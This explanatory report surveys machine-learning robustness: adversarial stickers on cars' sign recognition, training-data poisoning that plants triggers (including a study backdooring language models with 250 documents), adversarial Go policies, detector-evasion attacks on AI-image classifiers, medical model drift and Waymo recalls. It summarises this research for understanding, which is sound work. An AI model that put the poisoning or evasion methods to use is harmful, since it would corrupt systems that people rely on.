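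Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs (one did both), which made five combinations of car and sign. For each combination, the researchers tested stickers from three published attack methods, using two publicly available detection models to design each method's stickers. They ran each of the resulting 30 tests three times, driving at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the driver the sign when it was needed.

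Without stickers, the cars recognised every sign. With them, 28 of the 30 attacks never worked. The other two worked on all three drives, both against the same car's stop-sign reader, and the researchers reported the problem to its maker. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transferred attacks in the original papers. However, three drives are too few to rule out attacks that work only sometimes, since a sticker that works 30% of the time would fail on all three about a third of the time.

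Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory was a major reason for the low rate. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had passed it, even after the researchers had hidden it for a minute. A sticker must therefore hide the sign every time the car looks. A sticker that works on 90% of looks would hide the sign through ten independent looks only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). But memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. A 10% chance per look gives a 65% chance of at least one success in ten looks.

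The road tests give this explanation little support. No sticker fooled the only car without such a memory, and the car that stickers did fool had one.

An attack can also fool a detector without making the car drive badly. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the full system, which also tracks objects and plans the route. In simulations of three driving programs, *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that attacks that make a car stop often carry over from one program to another, while attacks with other aims require more tailoring.

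### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add training examples can plant a trigger, so that the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a large supply of clean data can strengthen the effect of the poisoned examples rather than dilute it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to read handwritten digits. They put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After training, the network misread 9.8% of new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as a 7 when they carried the patch. Adding 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network almost never made this mistake.

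In the first dataset, every image of a digit from 0 to 4 had a patch and was labelled "7", so either the shape or the patch could explain the label. The clean images ruled out the shape, so only the patch could explain the label. A company that tested the 500 suspicious images without the clean ones would therefore have badly underestimated the danger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and varied the number of poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Gibberish is fairly harmless, and in a related experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened the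 effect. But if an attacker needs a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed percentage, larger datasets don't make the attack harder.

### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of whether models are open to attack only because they aren't good enough yet, since programs such as KataGo play it far better than any human. The attacker also can't add noise to the board and has to win with legal moves.

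Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo and having it learn only from its own moves. The program could get KataGo's evaluation of any position but had no access to its parameters. Once the program won often enough, they matched it against a stronger version of KataGo or let KataGo search more positions. The process took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

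The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. The attacker loses to amateurs, however, and its only winning method is to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

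People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would normally leave no hope of beating a professional.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker then lost all 50 games in one test against an updated version. After more training, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against the same network, which was set to search much deeper.

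In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The defended program searched 65,536 positions per move in these games.

| Defence | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| Continued training on hand-made ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 42% |
| A different type of neural network (a vision transformer) | 78% |

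The defences did help, since a program can easily learn to beat any particular attacker, and new attackers generally had to work harder. One attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Most of the effective attacks were still variations on the ring, however. KataGo's developer made the same point about two of them in a comment on *Beyond the board*. The trained networks had to learn these variations almost one by one, although a novice who has been told about the ring can avoid them all.

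Wang, Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But their result shows that a system can have superhuman average performance without being hard to exploit.

### Detectors of AI-made images

In the road-sign tests, attacks became weaker outside the laboratory. For software that tells photographs from AI-made images, laboratory tests may instead make the software look more secure than it is in use. Social media platforms resize and compress pictures, which could erase an attacker's careful changes, but an attacker can plan for this.

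Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, built a detector on top of CLIP, an existing image model, and tested it on real photographs and images from the generator Stable Diffusion. On clean images it had an AUROC of 0.996. They then altered the fakes, but only in a strip at the top or bottom covering 22% of the height, where a meme might have its caption. No pixel changed by more than 6.3% of the brightness range. To make the changes survive posting, they looked for the δ that worked best on average over many simulated versions of the same picture:

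$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(f(t(x+\delta)),\,\text{"real"})\big]$$

Here *t* is a random mixture of resizing, compression and screenshot effects. With the strip at the bottom, AUROC fell to 0.705, and the share of fakes that passed as real rose from 5.5% to 78%. A single pattern reused on many images was less effective, with an AUROC of 0.923 and 34.5% of fakes passing.

The 78% figure is doubtful. If half the images are fakes, as in the balanced dataset that the paper describes, a detector that misses 78% of them can't be more than 61% accurate, but the paper gives its accuracy as 88.5%. In a second set of results, apparently for the same attack, the AUROC is 0.938 and 35.6% of fakes pass. Even that would be a serious failure for a detector that missed 1% of unaltered fakes in the same test. Budhkar and colleagues showed that an attack can survive this kind of processing. But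 they built the detectors themselves, simulated the platforms and gave the attacker full access, so their results don't show how often commercial detectors fail on real platforms.

### Is the attacker's access realistic?

Critics object that in many published attacks, the attacker has the model's parameters and controls every pixel, while a vandal with a sticker has neither advantage. The road tests support this objection, because attackers without knowledge of the cars' software succeeded only about an eighth as often as the original papers had reported.

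But some attackers need little access. The Go expert needed only game records, and the two successful stickers came from models that anyone can download. The average of 6.67% also understates what a determined attacker could do, because someone who rents the vulnerable car can test all the stickers in a car park, find one that works, and take it to a real junction.

Tests with full access are meant to find the worst case. A model that withstands every change within ε is safe from all attackers who are limited to such changes, whatever they know. If a model is safe only because its parameters are secret, that protection ends when the parameters leak or when an attack transfers from another model. A carmaker can't estimate from full-access tests alone how many drivers will meet a doctored stop sign, because that also depends on how many people want to make one.

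## How much do medical systems lose in new hospitals, later years and other countries?

All hospitals replace equipment, change how they keep records and see new kinds of patients, while few have to worry about doctored images. Hospitals usually find out what happened to each patient, so researchers can measure how these changes affect a model.

### The pneumonia detector away from home

Zech and colleagues, whose X-ray model learned to recognise hospitals, also made an early measurement of how much performance drops at a new hospital. Besides using datasets with fixed pneumonia rates, they trained models on the hospitals' unadjusted X-ray data. They tested each model on new patients from its own source and then on patients from elsewhere. The scores are AUROCs.

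| Trained on | Own source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The two single-hospital models lost 0.055 and 0.085 when tested at each other's hospital. Their smaller losses in Indiana could be due to chance, because so few X-rays there showed pneumonia.

The combined model's much larger apparent loss, 0.116, comes mostly from an inflated starting score. The model scored 0.931 on a test that mixed Mount Sinai and NIH patients, where recognising the hospital helped, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana is higher than both separate scores. It was also the best Indiana result of the three models, though their margins of error overlap.

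The hospitals also didn't label pneumonia in the same way. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a case whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from the labels rather than the model.

### Epic's sepsis model

In sepsis, an extreme response to infection damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83.

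In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. Patient Safety Solutions gives the model's sensitivity in that study as 33% and its specificity as 83%. At those rates, in 1,000 stays the model would flag 23 of the 70 patients with sepsis, miss the other 47, and raise about 158 false alarms.

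Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. The two sides had defined sepsis differently. The Michigan team used diagnostic criteria from the CDC and Medicare, according to the NHLBI, a US government health institute. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but called its definition, which relied on billing codes, imprecise.

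The measured performance also depends on which alerts the test counts. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Counting alerts that come after the order therefore credits the model with detecting infections that doctors already suspected.

Epic's sepsis model has also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.65. The heterogeneity index was 99.7%, which means that almost all the variation between results reflected real differences rather than sampling noise. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external evaluations, so the model's performance ranged from no better than chance to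 as good as Epic had said, depending on the hospital.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model (a large set of decision trees), and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version scored higher at every site, with a range of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

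All four health systems had retrained the new version before switching it on, so the study can't show how well it works straight from the supplier. Even after retraining, the same score meant different things at different sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. At these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

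The score also depends on how one counts predictions. At Michigan the new version scored 0.82 when each hospital stay counted once. It scored 0.75 when every prediction counted separately (the model makes one every 15 minutes) and sepsis had to follow within 12 hours. That gap is as large as the losses that Zech and colleagues measured between hospitals, even though both scores come from the same hospital. The study also left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because they met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count, and Epic advises against relying on the model's scores at that point.

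### Four systems that nobody changed

A model's performance can also decline over time within the same organisation. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after their introduction. Nobody retrained them or changed their inputs, alert thresholds or purpose during that time. The first predicts which inpatients will need intensive care within a day, and the second predicts sepsis. The third helps outpatient specialists diagnose patients from laboratory results and records, and the fourth uses CT and MR scans to estimate the risk of a bad outcome within 30 days.

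The table compares each system's results in validation, in its first six months of use, and after that.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| Diagnosis | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| Scans | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

The calibration slope measures whether a model spreads its predictions too widely. To find it, statisticians compare each predicted probability *p* with the frequency *q* at which the event really happens, and fit a line to the logarithms of the odds:

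$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *b* is the slope and *a* is the intercept. Perfect predictions give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. If the slope is below 1, the real differences between patients are smaller than the model predicts.

Suppose the sepsis system gives one patient a 50% risk and another 5%. Those are odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 19, so the predicted odds are 19 times as high for the first patient. With a slope of 0.69, the actual odds are only 19<sup>0.69</sup>, or about 7.6, times as high.

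To convert a single prediction into a real risk, one also needs the intercept, which for the sepsis system had fallen from 0.01 to −0.41. If Kopanitsa fitted the slope and intercept together, as is usual, the later predictions correspond to these risks:

| Predicted risk | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 8% | 20% | 40% | 63% |

Staff who relied on these predictions would worry too little about patients with low predictions and too much about those with high ones. But patients with higher predictions still have a higher real risk, so the ranking stays the same and AUROC doesn't reveal the problem. In the first six months, the sepsis system's AUROC fell by only 0.01, well within the margin of error, while its slope dropped to 0.86.

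Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails earlier and more consistently than discrimination. That describes the intensive care and sepsis systems well, but not the system that reads scans. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 overall, the largest drop of the four systems, while its calibration slope was at first statistically indistinguishable from 1. Comparing the sizes of the two declines is also a bit misleading, because a useful AUROC lies between 0.5 and 1, so a drop of 0.05 is a serious loss.

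### Missing and late data

Kopanitsa then examined what else changed as the slopes declined. A larger share of missing inputs was associated with a lower slope in all four systems, while changes in patient demographics were not associated with a lower slope in any of them. For the sepsis system, the standardised coefficient (where 0 means no association) was −0.38 for missing inputs, −0.27 for delays in the data and −0.04 for demographic changes, which is indistinguishable from zero.

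In the intensive care and sepsis systems, the gaps grew most among recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms that staff had yet to complete. The meaning of such a gap can change. Suppose that in the training data a missing lactate result (a blood test used in suspected sepsis) usually meant that the doctor saw no reason to order one. The model learns to treat a missing result as a sign of slightly lower risk. If the laboratory later gets slower, very sick patients will also have no result for the first few hours, and the model will underestimate their risk. The patients are no older or sicker than before, so a check on demographics would not reveal the problem.

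Missing data are also visible immediately, whereas the organisation had to wait 3 to 14 days to learn whether a patient had sepsis and up to eight weeks for a confirmed outpatient diagnosis.

Demographics may still matter. The patients of a single organisation change little in two years, and such small changes can't account for a decline. Kopanitsa makes a similar caveat. When a model is moved to another country, the population may be very different immediately.

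The study has other limits. It covers one organisation and keeps the systems anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether a particular product was at fault. Its findings on missing data are associations, and two quantities that both drift for two years will tend to correlate even if neither affects the other. (The pooled analysis did adjust for time, and changes in the data tended to come before the loss of calibration.)

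The alerts may also explain part of the decline. If staff treat patients early because the model predicts a 50% risk, they may prevent some cases. Fewer than half of these patients then fall ill, and the slope drops even though the prediction was right when the model made it. The intensive care and sepsis systems, which prompt staff to act, had the steepest declines in slope. Kopanitsa acknowledges this feedback but does not model it.

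### Models that held steady

Some models keep their discrimination for years. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained separate models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at each of two German hospitals. They used records up to 2017 at a community hospital and up to 2018 at a specialist heart and diabetes centre, then tested each model on every later year up to 2021.

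None of the six models had a significant change in AUROC between any two years, including the first two years of the pandemic. The sepsis model's AUROC went from 0.963 in 2018 to 0.956 in 2021 at the community hospital, and from 0.974 in 2019 to 0.984 at the heart centre. The study found a loss only in calibration, for some of the models, although Kopanitsa cites it as evidence that models may lose both calibration and discrimination over time.

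The community hospital's sepsis model would have flagged 11.9% of patients in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although 1.7% of patients had sepsis in both years. Even if the model had caught every case, about 86% of its alerts would have been false in 2018 and about 90% in 2021. The alert rate began rising before the pandemic, and the researchers attribute the rise to longer patient records with more observations. The heart centre's alert rate stayed near 13%.

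Cabanillas Silva and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models remained as useful as before. They base this on net benefit, a measure that adds up the correct alerts and subtracts the false ones at a discount:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of correct and false alerts, *N* is the number of patients, and *t* is the predicted risk at which the model raises an alert. The community hospital's sepsis threshold was 2.67%, so one correct alert counts as much as about 36 false ones. Between 2018 and 2021, false alerts rose by roughly 53 per 1,000 patients, which counts only as much as missing one and a half cases. The nurses who answer the alerts might not accept that weighting.

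The study is a simulation on old records, and several of its authors work for Dedalus, a company that develops such models. It scored each patient at the end of the hospital stay, after late laboratory results had arrived and staff had filled in the forms, so it can hardly detect the problem Kopanitsa found, that the model has to predict before the data are in. An earlier study by the same group ran the models in live use, and their average AUROC at discharge was only 0.006 lower than on old records.

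So the two studies conflict less than their AUROCs suggest. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues show that the link between a complete record and a diagnosis can last for years, even through a pandemic. Kopanitsa's results suggest that live models may decline because the records they use are incomplete.

### Across borders

The broadest comparison across places is *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026), a review of 171 studies, with 209,772 patients, of medical models that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using. The review calls a test "in-distribution" if it took place in the same country or city where the developers built the model, and "out-of-distribution" if it took place in another country or city.

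| | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same place | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| Elsewhere | 74.1% | 76.3% |

In the same place, the models were significantly more accurate than the clinicians. Elsewhere the difference was not significant.

The two rows come from different studies, which tested different models on different diseases, so the 8.8-point gap between them does not show that a model loses 8.8 points when it is used elsewhere. Suppose one model finds fractures with 90% accuracy everywhere, and another predicts sepsis with 70% accuracy everywhere. If eight of ten studies at home test the fracture model and two test the sepsis model, the average there is 86%. If those proportions are reversed elsewhere, the average is 74%. The gap is 12 points, even though neither model's accuracy has changed.

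In each study, clinicians judged the same cases as the model. Their accuracy differed by only one percentage point between the rows, which suggests that the cases elsewhere were not much harder. This is only a partial check, because the clinicians were different people with different training and workloads. "Elsewhere" also includes other cities in the same country, so the 74.1% does not measure the effect of moving a model to another country.

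There is only thin evidence for Chen and colleagues' encouraging conclusion that the models still matched clinicians even where they lost their advantage. In lower-middle-income countries, the models were right 76.7% of the time and the clinicians 82.2%. This 5.5-point gap was not statistically significant, but only about eight groups of patients came from these countries, and with so few, even a large gap could easily fail to reach significance. Chen and colleagues also note that matching overworked clinicians who lack specialist support may be too low a standard.

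None of the studies came from a low-income country, so the review contains no measurement of how well these systems work there or how much performance they lose. China and the United States together supplied almost half of the patient groups. Coverage is also patchy for the countries the review does include, because Chen and colleagues excluded 339 of the 510 studies they identified for lack of data on patients or performance.

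### The same model in two places

To isolate the effect of moving a model, researchers have to test the same model both where it was developed and elsewhere, and they often don't. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 studies of models for intensive care patients and found that only 14 had included an external validation. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis patients in intensive care, found external validation in 27 of 75 studies and prospective evidence in only three. Many of these tests moved a model between MIMIC and eICU, two public research databases of American records, so they reveal little about other countries' health systems.

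The losses varied widely among the kidney studies that reported both figures. One model's AUROC fell from 0.902 where it was developed to 0.889 elsewhere, and another's fell from 0.853 to 0.755. A model that predicted kidney injury two days ahead fell from 0.787 to 0.656, losing nearly half of its advantage over chance. These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of geography, since the outside hospital may treat sicker patients or measure urine output less often, and both affect who counts as a case.

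A single external test can also be misleading. One of the models scored 0.799 on its own data, 0.763 on one external dataset and 0.676 on another. If its developers had tested it on only the first external dataset, they would have found a loss of 0.04 and missed the loss of 0.12 on the second.

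## What do driverless cars show about rare situations?

Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospital stays in the Michigan study, so researchers could test Epic's model on thousands of cases. But driverless cars encounter many of their hardest situations so rarely that even a large fleet provides only a few examples. Stopped school buses and closed freeway lanes are two such situations that official records describe in some detail. Both involve Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet that runs driverless taxis in American cities.

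Recall notices from NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, show some of the variety of rare situations. (In the United States a recall can be a software update, with no trip to a garage.) By January 2024 Waymo had corrected software that could mispredict the movement of a towed vehicle. Later that year, according to NHTSA, it updated 672 cars that might fail to avoid a pole and then 1,212 that might hit chains and gates. In May 2026 Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

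These objects are all ordinary, but they can appear in an enormous number of combinations. Twenty features that a scene either has or lacks (such as rain, a cyclist, or a broken traffic light) allow 2²⁰, or about a million, different scenes. Real roads have far more than twenty such features, and people keep adding new ones.

### How many miles does it take?

Suppose an event happens on average once in ten million miles and is equally likely on every mile. The chance that a fleet drives *n* miles without meeting it is

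$$P(\text{none}) = (1-10^{-7})^n \approx e^{-n/10{,}000{,}000}$$

There is therefore a 37% chance that the event never occurs in ten million miles of driving. The last column of the table is based on two million miles a week, roughly what Waymo's fleet was driving in October 2025 according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

| Aim | Miles needed | Time for the fleet |
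|---|---|---|
| 63% chance of seeing the event at least once | 10 million | 5 weeks |
| 95% chance of seeing it at least once | 30 million | 15 weeks |
| Estimate its frequency with a standard error of 32% (10 events) | 100 million | about a year |
| Estimate its frequency with a standard error of 10% (100 events) | 1 billion | nearly 10 years |

A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would take more than 800 years to cover ten million miles. This driverless fleet covers that distance every five weeks, so it regularly encounters events that almost no individual driver ever will.

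Much rarer events can also be common in total if there are enough different kinds. With 10,000 kinds of event that each happen once in a billion miles, the fleet would meet one every 100,000 miles, or 20 a week. More driving would reduce the number of unfamiliar kinds very slowly. After 100 million miles, the fleet would still not have met about 9,000 of the 10,000.

### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side, extended. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car with no one in the driver's seat correctly stopped for such a bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. Because Waymo's fleet had driven more than 100 million miles, the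 agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The feature had caused no such trouble until Waymo changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, in a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and therefore drive on.

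Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles in that time, or 1.2 million miles per citation. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event that rare before the release, Waymo would have needed about 3.6 million miles of ordinary driving with the new software. Not every violation leads to a citation, so the distance needed was probably shorter. Staged encounters with buses would have taken far fewer miles.

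Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated every affected car to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. It announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 5 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. The school district in Austin, Texas, complained that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

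The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes one from 12 January 2026 in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On a clear morning in Austin, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hit. The report does not yet give a probable cause.

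On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the remedy had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools had recorded six more. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was still crossing.

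The query is not a finding that the remedy failed. Most of the incidents could have come after the update even if it made them less frequent. The faulty software had been in wide release for about nine weeks when the update was completed, and about 19 more weeks passed before the end of March 2026. If the update had halved the number of incidents per week, the later period would still have had slightly more of them. Outsiders can't calculate the two rates because NHTSA keeps the total count confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Still, halving the rate would be a poor result for an update that Waymo presented as the remedy.

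### Closed freeway lanes

The second case began in Phoenix, where one Waymo car drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to identify closures. A similar problem occurred on 18 May, when seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

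Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall in June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers all 3,871 vehicles that were capable of driverless freeway driving at the time. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave its remote assistants more ways to help. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

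They lasted less than five months. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the recall documents, reports that Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Three more followed on 9 November. The next day, another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The following week, Waymo stopped freeway trips throughout the United States.

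Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one of them over closed freeway lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this problem had caused no collisions or injuries and that the company had no finished remedy for it. The other recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed the update for this second problem on 6 November.

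News reports differ on the size of the November recalls. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for each, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871. NHTSA's filing shows that 3,871 was the size of the June recall, so that report probably repeated an old number. Unlike the June recall, the November recalls also cover Waymo's newer, sixth-generation system.

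| Action | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| School-bus investigation, October 2025 | 2,000 (estimate) |
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 |
| Construction-zone recall, June 2026 | 3,871 |
| School-bus recall query, November 2026 | 2,895 |
| Closed-lane and manual-traffic recalls, November 2026 | 4,488 each |

These counts include all cars that ran the software, whether or not they misbehaved. In both of its recall reports on buses and construction zones, Waymo put the share of vehicles with the defect at 100%.

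Shared software also breaks the assumption, used in the arithmetic of rare events, that every mile carries the same independent risk. Twelve of the 13 incidents in April and May happened on two days. If one car misreads a row of cones, the next car may well misread it too, whereas human drivers differ and many would read it correctly. These 13 incidents therefore provide much less information than 13 independent ones would, and a fleet can go for a long time without trouble and then have several failures in an afternoon.

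Waymo temporarily shrank its cars' operating domain, the stated conditions under which they are meant to work. It had to remove all freeways, although only closed lanes were a problem, because a car that cannot reliably tell when a lane is closed could not reliably follow a rule such as "drive on freeways except in closed lanes".

### Was a learned model at fault?

These cases are good evidence that the driving system as a whole was fragile, but weaker evidence about machine learning, because a driverless car combines learned models with hand-written rules, maps and remote staff. Waymo left the recall form's box for the cause of the defect empty in both reports. It explained the behaviour under other headings but did not identify which parts of the system had learned from data.

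In the school-bus case, Waymo's engineers changed the prediction method, which changed the predictions that fed the priority feature, even though the buses were the same as before. This resembles a hospital model that gets worse when somebody replaces the software supplying its data. The predictor may well be a neural network, but two hand-written rules could have conflicted in the same way.

In the January incident in Austin, the human assistant also made a mistake, but the car was partly at fault. It had to ask whether a bus with flashing lights, in clear daylight, had active signals, and it then acted on the wrong answer while the stop arms were still out.

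For the construction zones, Waymo told NHTSA that its cars had given too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, had not recognised the zone, or both. Failure to recognise an unfamiliar layout of cones may be due to distribution shift, whereas a car that recognises the cones and drives between them to avoid something else has its priorities wrong. Waymo's report does not give the number of cars with each fault.

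In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for much of the missing information, including the failure mechanism for each kind of behaviour, the role of remote assistance, and video showing the paths the software had predicted for other road users. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. That number is needed to convert the count of violations into a rate, and the recall report doesn't include it.

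Rarity explains why Waymo might miss a problem before it first appeared, but not why the problem returned after engineers had studied several examples. A likely reason is that "closed lane" covers many related situations. After cars ignored signs on ramps in Phoenix, others drove between cones near San Francisco. Similarly, the Go programs learned to resist one version of the ring attack and then lost to the next. The records support this explanation only loosely, because Waymo has not described the October and November incidents in enough detail to compare them with the earlier ones.

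### Safer on average

None of this shows that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. According to Rivers, the company says they have 95% fewer serious crashes. This figure is Waymo's own, and Rivers does not give the mileage or method behind it, so it deserves less weight than an independent comparison.

A fair comparison between driverless cars and human drivers has to match them by city and type of road, since freeways and city streets have different crash rates. It also has to count the same kinds of crashes for both. People often don't report minor bumps, while a driverless car's sensors record them all, so it's better to compare serious crashes.

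With enough miles, chance alone could not explain a 95% gap. If human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over the same 100 million miles and the fleet had one, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 72% to more than 99%. A poorly matched human comparison group could still bias the result, but only a very large bias could erase the reduction.

A big average improvement can coexist with repeated failures in one situation because the average weights each situation by how often it occurs:

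$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

Here *w*<sub>k</sub> is the share of miles driven in situation *k*, and *r*<sub>k</sub> is the crash rate there. In a hypothetical 100 million miles, human drivers have 100 injury crashes in ordinary traffic and one in closed lanes, while a driverless fleet has 15 and five. The fleet has 80% fewer injury crashes overall (20 instead of 101) but five times as many in closed lanes. Road workers therefore have reason to object to those cars, even if passengers are right to prefer them.

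Most of the incidents in the two cases would not affect a crash rate, because nobody was hit. But if one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, a fleet that made 25 such passes, the number that the Austin and Atlanta schools recorded, would still have a 97.5% chance of injuring nobody. A clean crash record over so few passes is therefore almost no evidence of whether the behaviour is safe.

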